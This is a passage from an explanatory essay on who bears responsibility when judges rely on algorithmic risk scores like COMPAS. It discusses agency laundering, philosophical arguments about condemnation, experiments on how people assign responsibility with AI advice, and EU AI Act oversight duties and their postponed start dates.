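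This is a fair description of the rules, but it is less clear that Loomis got a proper account. Rubel and colleagues acknowledge that Horne may have been making up reasons for a conclusion that came from the score. They reply that he would then have been obscuring COMPAS's role, not his own. That hardly helps Loomis, who would still have heard the wrong reasons for his sentence. Requiring independent reasons may even encourage judges to invent them, because a judge persuaded by the score has to give other reasons for the sentence.

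Rubel and colleagues argue that claiming a responsibility gap can itself be a way to launder agency. They discuss a manufacturer that sells a toy robot without fully testing it. When the robot knocks over a child, the manufacturer says machine learning is too opaque for anyone to have predicted the injury. A vendor that keeps its risk score formula secret would be doing something similar if it blamed a bad score on the model's complexity.

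People can also obscure their own responsibility by shifting it onto other people. Madeleine Elish describes humans in automated systems as a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame for what the system does. A vendor or department that answers every complaint by saying that scores are only advisory may be using the judge this way, particularly if it has told her nothing about how the scores work.

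Rubel and colleagues consider the objection that laundering is only a metaphor. They reply that the term names a distinct wrong, which is making it harder for others to demand reasons. That seems right, but it covers only part of the problem. A judge avoids laundering if she admits to a burglar that she added a year to his sentence because of a label she can't explain, but he still doesn't know what justifies the extra year.

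### Whether a judge who defers can condemn

A sentence also expresses disapproval. The philosopher Isaac Taylor argues that it can do so only if someone with the right public standing remains responsible for it. He imagines two judges. Judge Judy decides each sentence by her own judgment, while Judge Joe always follows a program that chooses sentences exactly as well as she does. Taylor thinks Joe's sentences lack something even when they are identical to Judy's.

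He argues, roughly, that a longer sentence conveys to the offender, the victim and the public that the crime was worse, and that this message is genuine only if the sentence is attributable to someone who judged the crime. Joe could overrule the program but has decided never to use his own judgment. On this view, he is therefore responsible for deferring to the program but not for the content of each sentence, so he condemns nobody.

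Officials could condemn crimes in the judge's place if they designed the program so that it predictably punished some crimes more harshly. A private company has no standing to speak for the community, so it can't do this unless democratic bodies closely control what it builds. Taylor calls his requirement *meaningful public control*. A judge satisfies it if she is able and willing to reach her own decision, but not if she simply obeys a company's secret formula.

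Jesper Ryberg doubts both steps of the argument. He asks why sentencing has to condemn anyone when the conviction and the punishment already do. Even if it must, he thinks Joe can still condemn the offender. Some countries set fixed fines for shoplifting, and a judge who tells a shoplifter that he did wrong and must pay the usual 100 dollars is surely condemning him, although she didn't choose the amount. Ryberg also imagines a president who apologises to the victims of a past injustice and lets an algorithm calculate their compensation. Few people would think the calculation made the apology less genuine.

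Ryberg's examples show that a person can condemn someone without choosing the penalty. They are less convincing when the length of a sentence expresses how strongly the crime is condemned, because then it matters who judged this burglary worse than another. With fixed fines, the legislature at least made that judgment in public.

A risk score is quite different from either philosopher's program, though. Joe's program recommends a sentence based on everything a good judge would consider. A risk score only predicts what the burglar might do later. If four years was the right response to the burglary, the judge expresses nothing about how bad it was by adding a fifth for risk, whether the risk estimate came from a program or from her own hunch. Taylor's argument gives her a reason to tell the burglar which part of the sentence is for the crime and which is for the risk.

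### Whom people hold responsible

Lima and colleagues tested how people assign responsibility for bail decisions. They recruited two groups of Americans online, of whom 200 and 194 passed the attention checks. The participants were younger, better educated and considerably more liberal than Americans in general. Each read descriptions of eight defendants from ProPublica's COMPAS data. In the first group's cases, a judge always followed advice, which came from an AI program for four defendants and from a human adviser for the other four. In the second group's cases, either the program or a human judge decided alone.

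Participants rated the adviser or decision-maker on eight kinds of responsibility, using a scale from −3 to 3. They rated humans higher than AI on having the task, the authority and the skills, and on making sure that someone did the job properly. But they blamed humans and AI about equally, and gave them similar ratings for causing the outcome and owing compensation. Ratings for blame and compensation were low for both.

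Participants gave answerability the highest ratings. They wanted both human and AI advisers to justify their advice, though AI advisers slightly less, and they wanted justifications equally from human and AI decision-makers. This fits Kiener's emphasis on answers over blame. The ratings don't show how people would divide responsibility for the burglar's sentence, because participants who read about advice rated only the adviser, not the judge who followed the advice or the company that built the program.

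In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how responsible people feel for their own decisions. In their experiment, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. They had seven seconds to choose among six actions, but for some participants, a simulated AI had ruled out all but four, two or one of the actions as unsafe. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did.

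People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others. They also felt that they had done less to cause it and had known less. It made no difference whether people had two, four or six actions to choose from. Ratings of the AI's developer stayed about the same in all the groups. (The paper is inconsistent about ratings of the AI itself. Its abstract reports no change, but its results include a difference between people with one option and people with six.)

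Everyone could also reject all the available actions, but people did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. Faas and colleagues suspect that rejecting them all didn't seem like a real choice, since doing nothing wouldn't have saved the drone. They warn that designers could offer people such pseudo-choices so that a human is formally in charge.

The participants had no drone training and their task had no real consequences, so the results are only suggestive about courts. But a judge with an advisory score is somewhat like the participants with two options, and a Louisiana parole board with an ineligible prisoner is like those with one. If judges react similarly, narrowing their choices won't make them feel much less responsible until they have no choice left. That is reassuring only if they also know enough to choose well. In the experiment, participants with two options felt as responsible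 as those with six, and their decisions were no more accurate.

### Legal duties to know

The law can reduce the problem of many hands by deciding in advance who must know what. Wisconsin's required warnings, the First Step Act's yearly reviews and the Canadian accuracy duty in Ewert each place this burden mainly on one party.

The EU's AI Act divides duties between *providers*, who develop a system, and *deployers*, such as courts or probation services, who use it. Its main duties concern systems that it classes as "high-risk". These include tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending, and systems that help judges apply the law to the facts of a case. Simple points tables written by hand probably don't count as AI, but the Dutch inspectorate thinks OXREC does.

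Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and must give deployers instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and limits. Deployers must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The overseers must be able to interpret the output, watch for automation bias and disregard the system when they should. People significantly affected by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

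Under these rules, the company in the burglar's case would have had to tell the department that it built the tool for treatment. The department could not then have used the scores in sentencing and claimed it didn't know. But the duties apply to organisations, so a breach wouldn't by itself show which official was to blame. It is also unclear whether explaining the system's "role" would include telling the burglar that his father's record had raised his score.

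Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but according to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in law enforcement. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that the duty to support staff's AI literacy still applies, although enforcement depends on whether each country has set up its supervisory authority.

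| Duty | Who has it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Support the AI literacy of staff who use the system | Providers and deployers | Applies |
| Make the system possible to oversee and supply proper instructions | Providers | Starts 2 December 2027 |
| Give oversight to competent people with training and authority | Deployers | Starts 2 December 2027 |
| Explain the system's role to the person affected | Deployers | Unclear |

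The literacy duty is modest, but it might at least discourage training like the podcast that taught Dutch probation officers to distrust their own judgment.

It is unclear whether the right to an explanation applies yet because of how legislators wrote the delay. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. The right to an explanation is in the ninth chapter, so it appears to have taken effect in August 2026 as planned. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in one of the delayed sections. A court could tell a defendant who asked for an explanation today that no risk tool will legally count as high-risk until December 2027.
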